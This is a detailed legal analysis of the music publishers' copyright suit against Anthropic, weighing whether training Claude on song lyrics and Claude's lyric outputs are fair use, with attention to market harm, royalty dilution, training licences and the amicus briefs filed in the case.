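The publishers' central claim is that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics so it could answer requests for them. They rely partly on Anthropic's own records and testimony. Music Business Worldwide quotes an internal memo from August 2023, two months before the lawsuit, which says that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT". It also reports that Anthropic co-founder Mann testified that certain content is "worth memorizing". The publishers also cite the fine-tuning data, in which they say reviewers preferred accurate lyrics to inaccurate ones.

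The memo is the weakest piece of evidence. It shows that someone at Anthropic knew models memorise text, but a company can know about a side effect without wanting it. Mann's testimony is more useful to the publishers because it suggests that Anthropic considered some memorisation desirable. But he may have been talking about texts such as the Gettysburg Address, which most people would want an assistant to be able to recite, rather than lyrics.

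The fine-tuning evidence is the strongest because it concerns lyrics specifically and a decision about how Claude should answer. It could also lead Lee to treat pretraining and fine-tuning as separate uses, a distinction neither side seems to emphasise. Rewarding a model for reciting a song correctly has a purpose much closer to a lyrics website's than training it on a large part of the web does.

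When Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music sued Anthropic in August 2026, they similarly alleged that it fine-tunes Claude "to specifically encourage replication" of their lyrics. The publishers' lead law firm in *Concord I* also represents Sony and Warner Chappell, so their allegation is not independent support.

As the publishers themselves point out, *Warhol* makes the test for the first fair use factor objective, so the result cannot depend only on what the copier says it intended. Anthropic therefore cannot win just by saying that it never wanted lyrics, and even a very damaging internal record could not settle the factor by itself. The records matter because they help show what Anthropic built Claude to do.

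### Whether lyrics helped Claude do anything else

The publishers' second argument is that Anthropic has no evidence that training on their lyrics enabled Claude's more impressive abilities, such as writing computer code, solving equations or interpreting radiology images. If those abilities came from other text, they cannot make the copying of lyrics transformative. This argument is effective partly because Anthropic has the burden of proof.

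Anthropic would find such evidence hard to produce. The most direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the lyrics and one without, and compare them. At about 300 words each, the lyrics of 499 songs come to around 150,000 words. Anthropic says it gathered hundreds of billions of words, so the lyrics would make up less than one word in a million, ignoring duplicates. Removing them would almost certainly make no measurable difference to Claude's ability to program.

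All the lyrics on the web together would be a much larger share, and they might well teach a model something about rhyme, metre, slang and the way people talk about love. This would give Anthropic the link it needs, but it could also hurt its case, because the abilities that lyrics are most likely to improve are also the ones closest to songwriting.

The publishers also argue more broadly that using human lyrics to produce machine-written ones defeats the purpose of copyright, which is to encourage people to create. They cite *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), in which an appeals court in Washington held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. Chhabria wrote similarly at the start of his *Kadrey* opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) that the main aim of copyright law is to preserve the incentive for human beings to create. But *Thaler*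 was about who can own a copyright and did not decide when copying is fair. People also use Claude to help them write their own work, which can involve plenty of human creativity.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic says it gathered lyrics only as part of the web's text and used all this material to teach Claude how language works, which is a different purpose from entertaining listeners or showing them a song's words. In its April motion, Anthropic therefore calls the use transformative and cites *Bartz* and *Kadrey* in support, according to PayAuthors.

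This argument's legal strength comes from the fact that copyright does not protect elements of language and songwriting such as grammar and rhyme schemes. If a developer has to copy lyrics to learn these elements, it is in a similar position to the defendant in *Sega*, which copied whole games to reach unprotected functional details. But Claude also learned the words of some songs, which copyright does protect.

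Konnath (2026) reported in *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight* that Anthropic also compared Claude with people who read various works and absorb their themes. Alsup made much the same comparison, and Chhabria rejected it. Even if the comparison is sound, it justifies only learning from lyrics, not reproducing them. A person who has learned "Halo" by heart has infringed nothing, but would still need a licence to print the words on a T-shirt.

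Like the publishers, Anthropic appeals to the purpose of copyright, but it emphasises the benefit to the public. In a filing quoted by PYMNTS, it argues that Claude is the sort of new idea that the Copyright Act "not only allows, but encourages", and that copyright owners should not be able to "veto" it. The publishers reply that they want payment and that adverse rulings would not stop AI. They add that Anthropic could stop using their lyrics, since it claims not to need them.

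*Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, defines the purpose of training in a related way, as researching, developing and improving AI, and traces that purpose back to university research. This history makes it harder to dismiss training as a commercial trick for avoiding licence fees. But the definition is so broad that it would cover almost any model, including one that only recited lyrics. In *Warhol*, the Court warned that most copying has some further purpose, which is one reason it wanted judges to compare purposes closely.

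### The dispute about need

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said in a sworn declaration that the company has "no interest" in the publishers' works specifically, and that works of a similar type are "fungible", or interchangeable, for the purposes of the model. This supports Anthropic's claim that it was not seeking lyrics. But in the final briefs, the publishers used the statement against the company. According to PayAuthors' summary of their August brief, they argue that if Anthropic had no particular need for their lyrics, it had no justification under *Warhol* for copying them.

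The publishers' conclusion depends on how Lee reads *Warhol*. The Court said a use can be justified in a broad sense if it has a different purpose and serves the goals of copyright, or in a narrower sense if the user needed to copy that particular work, as a parodist does. The narrower justification matters most when the two purposes are similar and the copy might replace the original. If Lee thinks training has a very different purpose, Anthropic may not have to show that it needed these 499 songs. But Kaplan's declaration becomes a serious problem if she thinks Claude's purpose overlaps with the publishers'.

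Anthropic replied in September that a general-purpose model required essentially all the text publicly available on the internet. This is compatible with Kaplan's statement, since a developer can need an enormous amount of text without needing any particular part of it. But the reply also shows why the choice between text and lyrics matters so much, because Anthropic describes a need for text rather than for lyrics in particular.

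In *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that Google could copy photographs to display small versions in its search results, and it did not require Google to prove that it needed each one. The case is an imperfect precedent because every copy helped people find that particular photograph, whereas the purpose Anthropic claims isn't tied to any particular song.

The publishers' claims are also in tension. They say that Anthropic valued lyrics enough to train Claude to recite them, and that it had no need for them. A party can argue in the alternative, and both claims could be true if Anthropic wanted Claude to answer lyric requests but could have sold a useful product without that feature. Still, the more the publishers stress that the lyrics were unimportant, the harder it is to believe that Anthropic copied them in order to supply them to users.

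Anthropic also argues in its reply that reproducing lyrics cannot have been the purpose of training, because lyrics are free online and Claude has guardrails against repeating them. The first reason isn't very persuasive, because a company may want its assistant to answer questions that people could also answer with a search engine. Many of the free sites also pay for licences. The guardrails are better evidence, but their value depends on when Anthropic introduced them, which the two sides dispute. Guardrails that existed when Anthropic trained the model suggest that it did not want Claude to recite lyrics, but guardrails added after the lawsuit may only show that it wanted to reduce its liability.

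### Three outputs under the test

The result of the test depends on the kind of output. If a customer asks for the words of "Halo" and Claude supplies all of them, the output serves the same purpose as a licensed lyrics website, Anthropic earns money from the service, and no other justification is obvious. The Ninth Circuit considered a similar case in *Leadsinger*, where a company sold a karaoke device that displayed lyrics on a screen. The company said it was helping people learn to sing, but the court found that its purpose was basically commercial and rejected fair use.

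Anthropic's main argument about such output is that the user makes the copy. If Lee agrees, Anthropic doesn't need a fair use defence for that output. If she disagrees, Anthropic might point to users with better purposes, such as a student who wants to analyse the song. But in *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), the Sixth Circuit held that a Michigan copy shop selling photocopied course readings could not rely on its customers' educational aims, though that decision doesn't bind Lee.

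When Claude combines lines from two existing songs, the closest precedent is *Dr. Seuss v. ComicMix*, which binds the judge. ComicMix produced *Oh, the Places You'll Boldly Go!*, a book that put characters from *Star Trek* into a close imitation of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* The Ninth Circuit held that the book was neither parody nor otherwise transformative, because it did not comment on Dr. Seuss's work and served much the same purpose. The publishers call Claude's mash-ups unlicensed commercial remixes, and quote *Warhol* for the point that new expression doesn't automatically make a remix fair.

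*ComicMix* makes a random blend of lyrics hard to defend, but it does not rule out every mash-up. A user could ask for a version of a love song that mocks its sentimentality, and the result might have the same defence as 2 Live Crew's parody. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that Lee raised the possibility of fair use at the October hearing. She may have to look at individual prompts and answers, because how much Claude borrowed and whether it commented on the original will vary.

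Finally, suppose Claude writes a song about leaving home that borrows no protected words. The song itself does not infringe, so the publishers use it to argue against the training. They say that an advertiser could ask Claude for a jingle instead of paying a songwriter whose lyrics Anthropic used to train it. The new lyrics would then serve the same purpose as the old ones, and *Warhol* treats substitution as a central concern.

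*Warhol* supports this argument less than it first appears to, because Condé Nast paid for a picture that incorporated Goldsmith's photograph, whereas the jingle incorporates nobody's lyrics. The copying in *Sega* also led to new games that competed with Sega's, and the Ninth Circuit saw those games as the kind of creative work that copyright is supposed to encourage. The publishers can answer that the company in *Sega* copied to reach technical details, while the value of a lyric lies in its expression. They can also say that no game company could produce games as fast as Claude writes songs, but that is mainly an argument about market harm.

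### The nature of lyrics and the amount copied

The second factor favours the publishers. In *Leadsinger* the Ninth Circuit said that song lyrics fall "within the core of copyright protection". Anthropic has little answer to that, though it can point out that the songs were already published, since copying unpublished work is harder to excuse. But the factor seldom decides a case, and the Ninth Circuit said in *ComicMix* that it is usually not very significant. In *Bartz*, Alsup counted it against Anthropic and still found the training fair.

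The third factor, the amount copied, matters more, but its weight depends on the purpose. Under *Campbell*, a judge asks whether the amount was reasonable for what the user was trying to do. Anthropic copied entire lyrics for training, which would normally count against it. But the Ninth Circuit treated this factor as neutral in *Perfect 10*, because Google had to copy whole photographs for its search engine to work. Alsup and Chhabria went further and decided the factor in favour of developers that had copied whole books.

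On Claude's output, the publishers cite *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), in which a magazine lost after printing about 300 words from President Gerald Ford's memoir of more than 200,000 words. The memoir was unpublished, and the magazine had taken its most newsworthy passages, so the case does not mean that 300 words are always too many. But 300 words might be an entire song. If Claude outputs the whole lyric, the third factor clearly favours the publishers. For a mash-up, the third factor depends on how much Claude borrowed.

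Claude's output could affect the third factor for training too. Alsup's finding on this factor in *Bartz* relied on the lack of infringing output, so the publishers' evidence that Claude regurgitated lyrics could lead Lee to weigh the factor against Anthropic.

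## Judging harm to the market for lyrics

Under the fourth factor, Lee has to decide whether Anthropic's use of the lyrics damages the market for them or lowers their value. The publishers say that Claude replaces licensed sources of lyrics, that songs written with AI take royalties from human songwriters, and that Anthropic is undermining a new market for AI training licences. The first claim has the firmest legal basis, but the publishers have offered little public evidence that they have lost money in any of these ways.

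### Harm that has not happened yet

The publishers could still win even if they have not lost any money so far. In *Campbell*, the Supreme Court told judges to consider both the harm a defendant has already caused and the harm that would result from "unrestricted and widespread conduct" of the same sort. One student who photocopies a textbook costs the publisher almost nothing, but the publisher might go out of business if every student did it.

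The Ninth Circuit has applied this rule strictly. ComicMix never published its *Star Trek* version of Dr. Seuss, so the owner can't have lost any sales to it. ComicMix still lost on the fourth factor, because the owner regularly licensed adaptations and ComicMix had no convincing evidence that books like its own would leave that market unharmed. In *McGucken v. Pub Ocean* (2022), a website used a photographer's pictures of a temporary lake in Death Valley without permission. He had licensed them to other websites for similar articles. The court held that he only had to show that the use would hurt his potential market if it became widespread, and rejected the fair use defence.

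The rule has limits. In *Campbell* the Court said that copyright does not protect a song's owner from losing demand because a harsh parody makes the song look ridiculous. A judge also has to describe the conduct before imagining it as widespread, and that description can decide the result. Google would have little reason to keep paying for the lyrics in its search results if every AI company recited lyrics on request without paying, but lyrics websites might hardly be affected if every company trained on web text and reliably stopped its model from reciting lyrics.

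Anthropic also has the burden of proof. The Court warned in *Campbell* that a defendant would find it hard to prove fair use "without favorable evidence about relevant markets". Anthropic's favourable evidence is mainly an expert analysis of interest in lyrics and remarks Universal made to its investors.

### Licensed sources of lyrics

LyricFind and Musixmatch sublicense the publishers' lyrics to search engines and to websites such as Lyrics.com. Genius, the streaming services, Facebook and YouTube have their own licences. Concord Music Group and the other publishers say that people use these services to look up the words of a song, identify a song from a line they remember, and find translations. The publishers say that Claude has supplied their lyrics in response to all three kinds of request.

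Claude could replace a licensed lyrics site, because a person who gets the full lyrics from Claude doesn't need to visit one. Whether the publishers lose money immediately depends on their contract with the site. If the site pays them each time it displays a lyric, or shares its advertising revenue with them, each lost visit reduces the payment. If it pays a fixed fee, the publishers lose nothing until the site asks for better terms or declines to renew.

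The publishers argue that Anthropic denies them their usual fees, makes the lyrics less valuable to licensees, and threatens revenue from existing licences. But in making this argument they don't name a licensee that left or a fee that fell. In March 2025, Lee also found no evidence of lost deals or worse terms in the existing licensing markets, as Loeb & Loeb noted. She was deciding whether to grant an injunction against training, so that finding does not bind her now, but the publishers have since had another year to find an example.

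Anthropic answers with an expert analysis that, according to PayAuthors, found Claude has not reduced interest in online lyrics. This is plausible. When the two sides planned their sample of Claude's records, they seem to have assumed that about 60 exchanges in every million would involve lyrics. At that rate, a billion exchanges would include only 60,000 involving lyrics, and losing that many visits would probably make little difference to a big lyrics website.

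The analysis is less useful for judging widespread conduct because it measures the effect of only one assistant, and for part of the period it covers, Anthropic was trying to stop Claude from giving out lyrics. An assistant that always supplied them would attract many more requests. Anthropic can reply that its guardrails are part of the conduct Lee has to imagine becoming widespread. That is a good answer for recent models but a weaker one for earlier versions of Claude, which the publishers say gave their investigators the lyrics to all 499 songs.

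Better evidence might come from the period when Anthropic strengthened its guardrails. An economist could compare visits to licensed lyrics pages before and after the change, both for songs that Claude used to recite and for songs that it usually refused to recite or got wrong. If Claude had been drawing visitors away, visits to pages for the first group should have recovered. The effect might be too small to detect, though. A jury would more easily understand testimony from a licensee that it had asked for a lower fee because chatbots were giving away the same lyrics.

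Even without such evidence, the publishers have a strong argument about complete lyrics. Under *Campbell*, market harm is likely when a commercial use simply duplicates the original and can replace it. Chhabria also said in *Kadrey* that harm would be easier to find if a model could regurgitate the plaintiffs' books. But the argument mainly concerns the copies in Claude's output. If Lee decides that users make those copies, Anthropic can argue that she should not count them as harm caused by training. The publishers would answer that Claude could not have reproduced the lyrics without being trained on them, and that the fourth factor covers the foreseeable consequences of copying.

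### Samples, sheet music and other derivative works

The market that Lee must consider includes derivative works. The publishers license lyrics for remixes, samples, sheet music, karaoke, books, magazines, greeting cards and merchandise. They also license interpolations, in which a musician re-records part of an older song in a new one. They say that Claude combines their lyrics with other text in many of the same ways, and they cite *McGucken* for the principle that a copy of the same type as licensed works can destroy a derivative market.

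Claude's text replaces some of these products much better than others. A sample is a piece of an actual recording, which Claude doesn't supply. A musician needs the publisher's permission to release a song that interpolates a famous chorus, and a company needs it to print a lyric on greeting cards, wherever they got the words. Claude makes it slightly easier to obtain the words, but anyone could already find them free online. The publishers would therefore need evidence that people who use Claude are more likely to skip the licence.

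The argument is more convincing where the customer wants only the text. A guitarist who asks for the words of a song with chords above them may no longer need to buy a songbook, and the publishers say that Anthropic's records include requests for chords. The same reasoning applies to translations. These examples would be more persuasive if the publishers could show how often Claude gave complete and usable answers.

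Mash-ups are harder to classify. Lee suggested at the October hearing that some of them might be fair use, as Law360 reported. In *Campbell* the Court said the market for derivative works includes only those that creators would generally develop or license, and songwriters seldom license attacks on their own songs. A mash-up that mocks a lyric may therefore cause no market harm that weighs against fair use, but one that simply joins two choruses competes with a licensed remix.

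### How AI songs could dilute royalties

The publishers also object to AI-generated lyrics that copy nothing. Their argument follows the market dilution theory that Chhabria described in *Kadrey* and the Copyright Office accepted. In music, the theory applies most clearly to the way streaming services pay royalties.

A service such as Spotify puts a share of its revenue into a pool and divides the pool in proportion to streams. For example, if the pool for one month is $1,000,000 and subscribers play 100 million streams, each stream earns one cent, and a song with 1 million streams earns $10,000. If subscribers also play 5 million streams of AI-generated songs and the pool stays the same, the total rises to 105 million streams. The song still has 1 million streams, but its payment falls to about $9,524, and the owners of the AI songs collect about $47,600. If the AI songs instead replaced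 5 million streams of human songs, spread evenly across those songs, the song would have 950,000 of the 100 million streams and would earn $9,500.

The real calculation is more complicated because record companies, publishers and songwriters divide the money. But the example shows how a song can lose income even if it keeps all its listeners and nobody copies any of its words. Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026) accepts that money paid to AI music leaves less for everyone else, and describes the legal dispute as one over whether this kind of harm counts against fair use.

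Anthropic argues that fair use is "anchored on the problem of substitution, not competition", so the question is whether it used a lyric for the lyric's own purpose, not whether a transformative technology helped new competitors enter the market. It also points out that no particular lyric written by Claude replaces any particular lyric used to train it. Two law professors who support Anthropic object that the publishers are in effect claiming protection for whole genres, according to Complete Music Update (2026).

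Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed on this same question, and Judge Lee can follow either of them. If she follows Chhabria, the publishers still have to show that the streams are connected to Claude.

### From Claude's lyrics to the royalty pool

The publishers told Lee that the harm "is not hypothetical", according to Complete Music Update's *Claude's AI lyrics cause market dilution say music publishers*. They wrote that people use Claude to produce huge numbers of lyrics, and that AI songs made "with tools like Claude" are saturating streaming services and climbing the Billboard charts. The claim about AI songs depends on the words "tools like", because Claude writes text, and a song also needs music and usually a voice.

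Lyrics from Claude can reach Spotify only if someone turns them into a recording. Many people who make AI songs use a music generator such as Suno or Udio, which can write the words as well as the music. Other AI songs have human lyrics or none. The 5 million records that Anthropic had to produce could show how often users ask Claude for new lyrics, but not how many of those lyrics ended up on Spotify. The publishers could trace some of them by searching streaming services for lyrics that appear in the records, or by questioning people who upload a lot of AI music.

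People would also have to listen to the recording. The publishers cite an estimate from the French streaming service Deezer that people were submitting more than 60,000 AI-generated tracks a day by January 2026, and that AI tracks made up 3% of all streams, as Music Business Worldwide reported. If those streams all earned royalties, human-made music would get 97% of the pool, and the song in the example would earn $9,700 instead of $10,000. But some people use bots to play their own AI tracks and collect royalties, and a service that detects this fraud can exclude those streams when it divides the pool. The daily number of new tracks is even weaker evidence of harm, because tracks that nobody plays earn no royalties.

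Any harm to the market also has to be traced to the training on lyrics. Claude might be able to write a passable pop song after learning from poetry, fiction, conversation and songs whose copyright has expired. If so, AI songs would dilute the royalty pool even if Anthropic had never copied a protected lyric, and the copying would not be the cause. Having listeners judge songs from two models, one trained with lyrics and one without, would help settle this question and would also help with the first factor.

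The rule about widespread conduct fills some of these gaps. According to PayAuthors, the publishers argue in their August brief that they need only show that harm would be likely if the use became widespread, so they may not have to show that Claude wrote the words of any song now on the charts. They can ask Lee to imagine every developer training on lyrics without paying. But she would still need a reason to think that AI songs attract listeners because of this training, rather than because of the separate development of machines that compose and sing. The publishers' evidence about streaming does not distinguish between these two causes.

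The publishers also quote interviews with creative professionals that Anthropic conducted using Claude. Some interviewees feared that AI would "infinitely generate new music" or cause "streaming platform saturation". Anthropic collected these remarks from its own customers, which is embarrassing for the company, and they show that people outside the lawsuit share the worry. But they are weak evidence of harm because they record musicians' fears about the future rather than what has happened to royalties.

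The publishers also argue that a flood of AI music will crowd out new songwriters and discourage others from starting. This might be the most serious effect, but the statute refers to the market for "the copyrighted work", and people who have not yet written a song have no work among the 499. Lee could take the effect on new songwriters into account when she considers the purposes of copyright, but it is harder to treat it as damage to the value of an existing song such as "Halo".

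Lost sales may be easier to trace to Claude in advertising. An agency that uses a jingle written by Claude does not need the recording to succeed on Spotify, and it may not care who wrote the words. Invoices or testimony from agencies that stopped commissioning songwriters would be direct evidence of competition. But those songwriters would usually have lost commissions for new jingles, not licence fees for existing songs, so the publishers would also need to show that some agencies had used Claude instead of licensing a song from the publishers' catalogues.

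### What Universal told its investors

On a call with investors in March 2026, the month the publishers filed their motion, Universal Music Group's chief digital officer, Michael Nash, said the company saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more* gives the figures behind the remark. The ten most prominent AI acts of 2025, as identified by Billboard and the data company Luminate, ranked between 7,049th and 92,141st in the world. Together they had less than 0.015% of the streams of the top 50,000 acts in the United States.

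A share of 0.015% would cost the song in the invented example about $1.50 out of $10,000, a two-hundredth of the loss implied by Deezer's 3%. Both figures could be accurate, because they measure different things. Universal counted only ten acts, while Deezer's estimate covered all the AI music on its service, including a huge number of tracks with very few listeners each. Universal's figures are also compatible with AI songs appearing on the Billboard charts, since a song can enter some of Billboard's specialised charts with fairly modest sales.

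Anthropic quoted Nash in its April motion and, according to PayAuthors, repeated in September that Universal had publicly denied that generative AI was causing competitive harm to music publishing. The remark deserves some weight because Universal knows its own revenue better than any outside expert does, and because it contradicted what Universal's lawyers were telling Lee at about the same time.

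Nash's statement does not settle the question, however. A loss too small to matter to investors in a company of Universal's size could still be real. Nash was talking about revenue so far, while *Campbell* requires a judge to consider the potential market. Executives also have a reason to reassure investors, while plaintiffs have a reason to emphasize harm in court. Concord and ABKCO did not make the statement, although they would have trouble explaining why AI songs were hurting them but not Universal.

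On a later earnings call, Nash went further. Music Business Worldwide quotes him as saying that Universal had its highest share of the recorded music market since 2013 while the number of AI tracks was rising, and that this was "empirical disproof" of the idea that dilution explained any problem with its market share. This is good evidence about market share, which he had been asked about, but it is less useful for judging royalties. If AI music took 3% from every record company, Universal's share of what remained would not change. Market share in recordings is also a poor guide to income from lyrics.

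The day before the second October hearing, Universal Music Group (2026) reported faster growth in subscriptions for the third quarter. A growing pool can hide dilution, because a publisher may earn more than last year and still earn less than it would have without AI songs. But such a publisher needs a way to estimate that loss, and neither Deezer's figures nor the interviews provide one.

Lee had scheduled the remaining motions about expert witnesses for the 30 October hearing, so she may not consider all the expert testimony. Without a reliable estimate linking Claude to lost royalties, the publishers' dilution argument would depend mostly on prediction. Prediction might be enough to stop Anthropic from winning the fourth factor outright, because Anthropic has the burden of proof, but it is a weak basis for ruling that no reasonable jury could side with Anthropic.

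### Licences to train AI

The publishers also want to be paid for training itself. They say that copyright owners have made hundreds of agreements with AI developers, and that the publishers themselves have licensed songs for training to several companies, including the AI music companies Udio and Klay Vision. They are discussing more agreements. They argue that Anthropic is destroying this market while it is still developing, because few companies will pay for something that a competitor takes for free.

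The publishers rely partly on *VHT v. Zillow*. The photography company had licensed only a handful of its pictures for the kind of use at issue, but the Ninth Circuit thought this was enough to make the market "more than 'hypothetical'". The publishers also quote an early ruling in the *Fox* case against Dish. The trial judge found that copies Dish made for internal testing were probably not fair use, partly because Fox already licensed copies of its programmes in other formats. This helps the publishers because training copies are internal too.

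The deals show that some AI companies will pay for songs, but not that a company building a general-purpose language model would pay for lyrics. A music generator depends on music, so its developer has an obvious reason to want a large catalogue and the industry's goodwill. Udio also made its deal with Universal to settle a lawsuit, so it was paying partly to end the litigation. Contracts in which developers of models like Claude paid specifically for lyrics would be much better evidence, particularly if they included a price. So would a developer's testimony that it had abandoned negotiations because Anthropic was not paying.

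Anthropic's objection would apply however strong the evidence was. Anthropic (2024) argued early in the case that training harmed no "cognizable market", meaning one that the law takes into account, and in its April motion it repeated that the publishers cannot claim such a market for training licences. Claiming one would be circular, as Chhabria objected in *Kadrey*, because a judge who counts the lost fee as harm has already assumed that the training was not fair use. Ballard Spahr points out that every defendant would fail such a test, since anyone who copies without paying has avoided a fee.

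The publishers' main answer comes from *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). Scientists at the oil company had photocopied articles from research journals, whose publishers offered photocopying licences through a central agency. The Second Circuit recognised the danger of circular reasoning and tried to avoid it by counting only markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". It counted the lost fees because companies could already buy permission conveniently. The RIAA (2026), which represents American record labels, argues in a brief supporting the music publishers that a market in licences to train on lyrics already exists and that Anthropic's copying affects it.

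An existing market reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A cautious company may buy a licence it doesn't legally need, because the licence costs less than a lawsuit. If enough companies do this, a market appears, and a judge who treats that market as proof of a right would make licences legally required because companies had been cautious. The Supreme Court recognised a similar problem in *Campbell*, where it refused to hold 2 Live Crew's request for permission against the group. It reasoned that people should be able to ask for a licence without giving up the argument that they don't need one.

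*Texaco* is also less similar to this case than it seems. The scientists photocopied articles to read them, which is what the journals were for, and the court thought the copying was barely transformative. The publishers' argument about training fees is therefore strongest if Lee has already rejected Anthropic's account of its purpose in copying. The contrast between *Ross* and the two California rulings also suggests this.

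Lee has been sceptical about the evidence before. When she refused the injunction in 2025, she wrote that the publishers' declarations about the effect on AI licensing "fail to provide details or specifics", as quoted in TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. The deals with Udio and Klay Vision are more specific evidence, but they also show that the market has grown while Anthropic was training without a licence. The publishers would say that it would have grown faster if Anthropic had paid for one.

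### Weighing public benefit

In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court said that judges should compare the money the copyright owner (in *Concord*, the publishers) is likely to lose with the benefits the copying is likely to bring the public, especially benefits connected with the creation of new works. The Court ruled that Google made fair use of about 11,500 lines of Oracle's code, which Google had copied into its Android phone software so that programmers could use commands they already knew.

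This fits Anthropic's argument to Lee that copyright exists mainly to serve the public, not to reward authors. The comparison with *Oracle* is imperfect because the Court stressed that computer code is functional, and song lyrics are not. But the principle is not limited to software, and a tool used by millions of people clearly benefits the public in some way.

The publishers reply, as they did on the purpose of the use, that Claude's other abilities have nothing to do with their lyrics. The public would still have Claude if Anthropic paid for lyrics or left them out, so on this view the only relevant benefit is whatever Claude gains from having the lyrics free. That is a fair point, and Anthropic will find it hard to answer while maintaining that it has no interest in these particular songs. Its best reply is that the owner of every other page on the web could make the same argument, and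 that a developer that had to negotiate with all of them could not have built Claude.

Lee could also rule that the training was unlawful without imposing the "veto" that Anthropic fears. The Supreme Court noted in *Campbell* that judges need not automatically stop an infringing use when the public has a strong interest in it, and can award damages instead. Lee could therefore allow Anthropic to keep offering Claude, which makes the threat to the public smaller than it first appears. However, large damages across many such cases could affect which companies can afford to build models.

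Each side measures benefit on one scale and harm on another. Anthropic counts everything Claude does as a benefit, but counts as harm only the sales lost when one lyric directly replaces another. The publishers count all AI music as harm, whoever made it, but count as benefit only what their own lyrics added to Claude. A consistent comparison would use the same scale for both. On a narrow scale, the 499 songs probably contributed almost nothing to Claude's general abilities, and training on them probably diluted the market very little. On a broad scale, training on all the text of the web produced something very valuable and may also do serious damage to people who write for a living.

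## Weighing the briefs from outside groups

In *Concord I*, twelve organisations support the publishers in two joint briefs, and six organisations and two law professors support Anthropic in four other briefs. They argue mainly about fair use, especially market harm, and say little about whether Anthropic or the user makes the copies in Claude's output.

### What an outsider can do in a trial court

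An amicus, or "friend of the court", can give the judge arguments and information, but can't call witnesses, question the other side's experts or appeal the result. Federal appeals courts have a detailed rule about amicus briefs, but federal trial courts don't, so outsiders ask the judge for permission, and the judge has wide discretion. The Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) is one such request. It comes from a lawsuit over the Mosaic language models, which is before another judge in Lee's district.

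The groups in *Concord I* went through the same process. Weigensberg wrote in *Pryor Cashman Continues to Support Creative Community in AI Copyright Case* that his firm had asked the court to accept the music industry's brief. ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists all six briefs as "proposed", and there seem to be no reports that Lee accepted or refused any of them. Whether she accepted them probably makes little practical difference, because a judge has to look at a proposed brief to decide whether to allow it and can read the cases it cites either way.

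An amicus brief is a poor way to prove facts. On summary judgment, Lee has to rely on the evidence the two sides submit, such as documents and sworn testimony. A news article cited in an amicus's footnote is not that kind of evidence, and nobody has questioned its author under oath. But judges use general information about an industry when they decide what a legal rule should be. A list of licensing deals could therefore help persuade Lee that lost training fees should count as harm, but it could not show that Claude cost the publishers any money.

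Checking who paid for a brief, who would gain if the judge accepted its argument, and whether it adds anything to what the party it supports has already told the judge can help a reader weigh it. A brief that adds nothing new mainly shows that the party has allies.

### Who filed the briefs, and what they stand to gain

The publishers' allies filed two briefs on 30 March 2026, a week after the publishers' motion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *RIAA, NMPA, and more file amicus brief backing UMG, Concord and ABKCO*. The RIAA filed one jointly with the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA), the American Association of Independent Music (A2IM), SoundExchange, Songwriters of North America, the Black Music Action Coalition, the Music Artists Coalition and the Artist Rights Alliance. The Association of American Publishers filed the other, *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM,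 and Authors Guild* (2026), jointly with the News/Media Alliance, the journal publishers' association STM and the Authors Guild. Many of these groups had also supported the publishers' request for an injunction, according to the News/Media Alliance.

Anthropic's allies filed their briefs on 27 April, according to the court's stamps, a week after Anthropic's motion. Some lists give 29 April. Weld (2026), in *Tech Groups Urge Court To Find AI Training Is Fair Use*, reported that five technology industry groups had backed the company. These are almost certainly Chamber of Progress and Engine Advocacy, which filed one brief together, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2026), NetChoice and A.I. Progress, which filed another. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights organisation, filed separately, as did the scholars Edward Lee and Rebecca Tushnet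 in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors* (2026).

| Filers | Whom they speak for | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| RIAA, NMPA and six other music groups | record labels, music publishers, songwriters and performers | licence fees and less competition from AI songs |
| Association of American Publishers and three other groups | publishers of books, news and journals, and professional writers | a stronger position when selling licences to AI companies |
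| CCIA, NetChoice and A.I. Progress | technology and internet companies | cheaper training data and less risk of lawsuits |
| Chamber of Progress and Engine | technology companies and startups | the same |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | more than 30,000 members and, by its own account, technology users | no declared commercial interest, but it campaigns for broad fair use |
| Edward Lee and Tushnet | themselves | no direct interest, but Edward Lee has published similar arguments |

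The music groups have the closest ties to a party. They disclose that some of the publishers in the case, or companies affiliated with them, belong to the NMPA or the RIAA. They state that nobody except the groups, their members and their lawyers paid for the brief, so the plaintiffs may have contributed as members. The book, news and journal groups state that no party paid for theirs. They acknowledge that their members sell licences to AI companies and that a finding of fair use could disrupt this business.

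CCIA and its partners included no statement about their members or funding in their brief. Members of CCIA and NetChoice have included Amazon, Google and Meta, which all develop AI models. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, as the RIAA points out. But these companies have mixed interests, because they pay for music licences elsewhere in their business.

Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) describes Chamber of Progress as backed by big technology companies. In October 2025, the group asked President Trump to have the government oppose large class actions over AI training. The Electronic Frontier Foundation is more independent of the industry, but not completely separate from this campaign. In the Mosaic case, it filed a joint brief with Chamber of Progress, and its lawyers represented both groups (Electronic Frontier Foundation,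 2026).

The professors declare that no party paid for their brief. But Edward Lee had already written an article called *Copyright Dilution Under Constitutional Scrutiny*, which the professors and CCIA both cite and the RIAA criticises. So when the professors and CCIA agree, they are partly agreeing with Lee's work. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, one of the main public trackers of the case, discloses that its author took part in the professors' brief.

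### The publishers' allies

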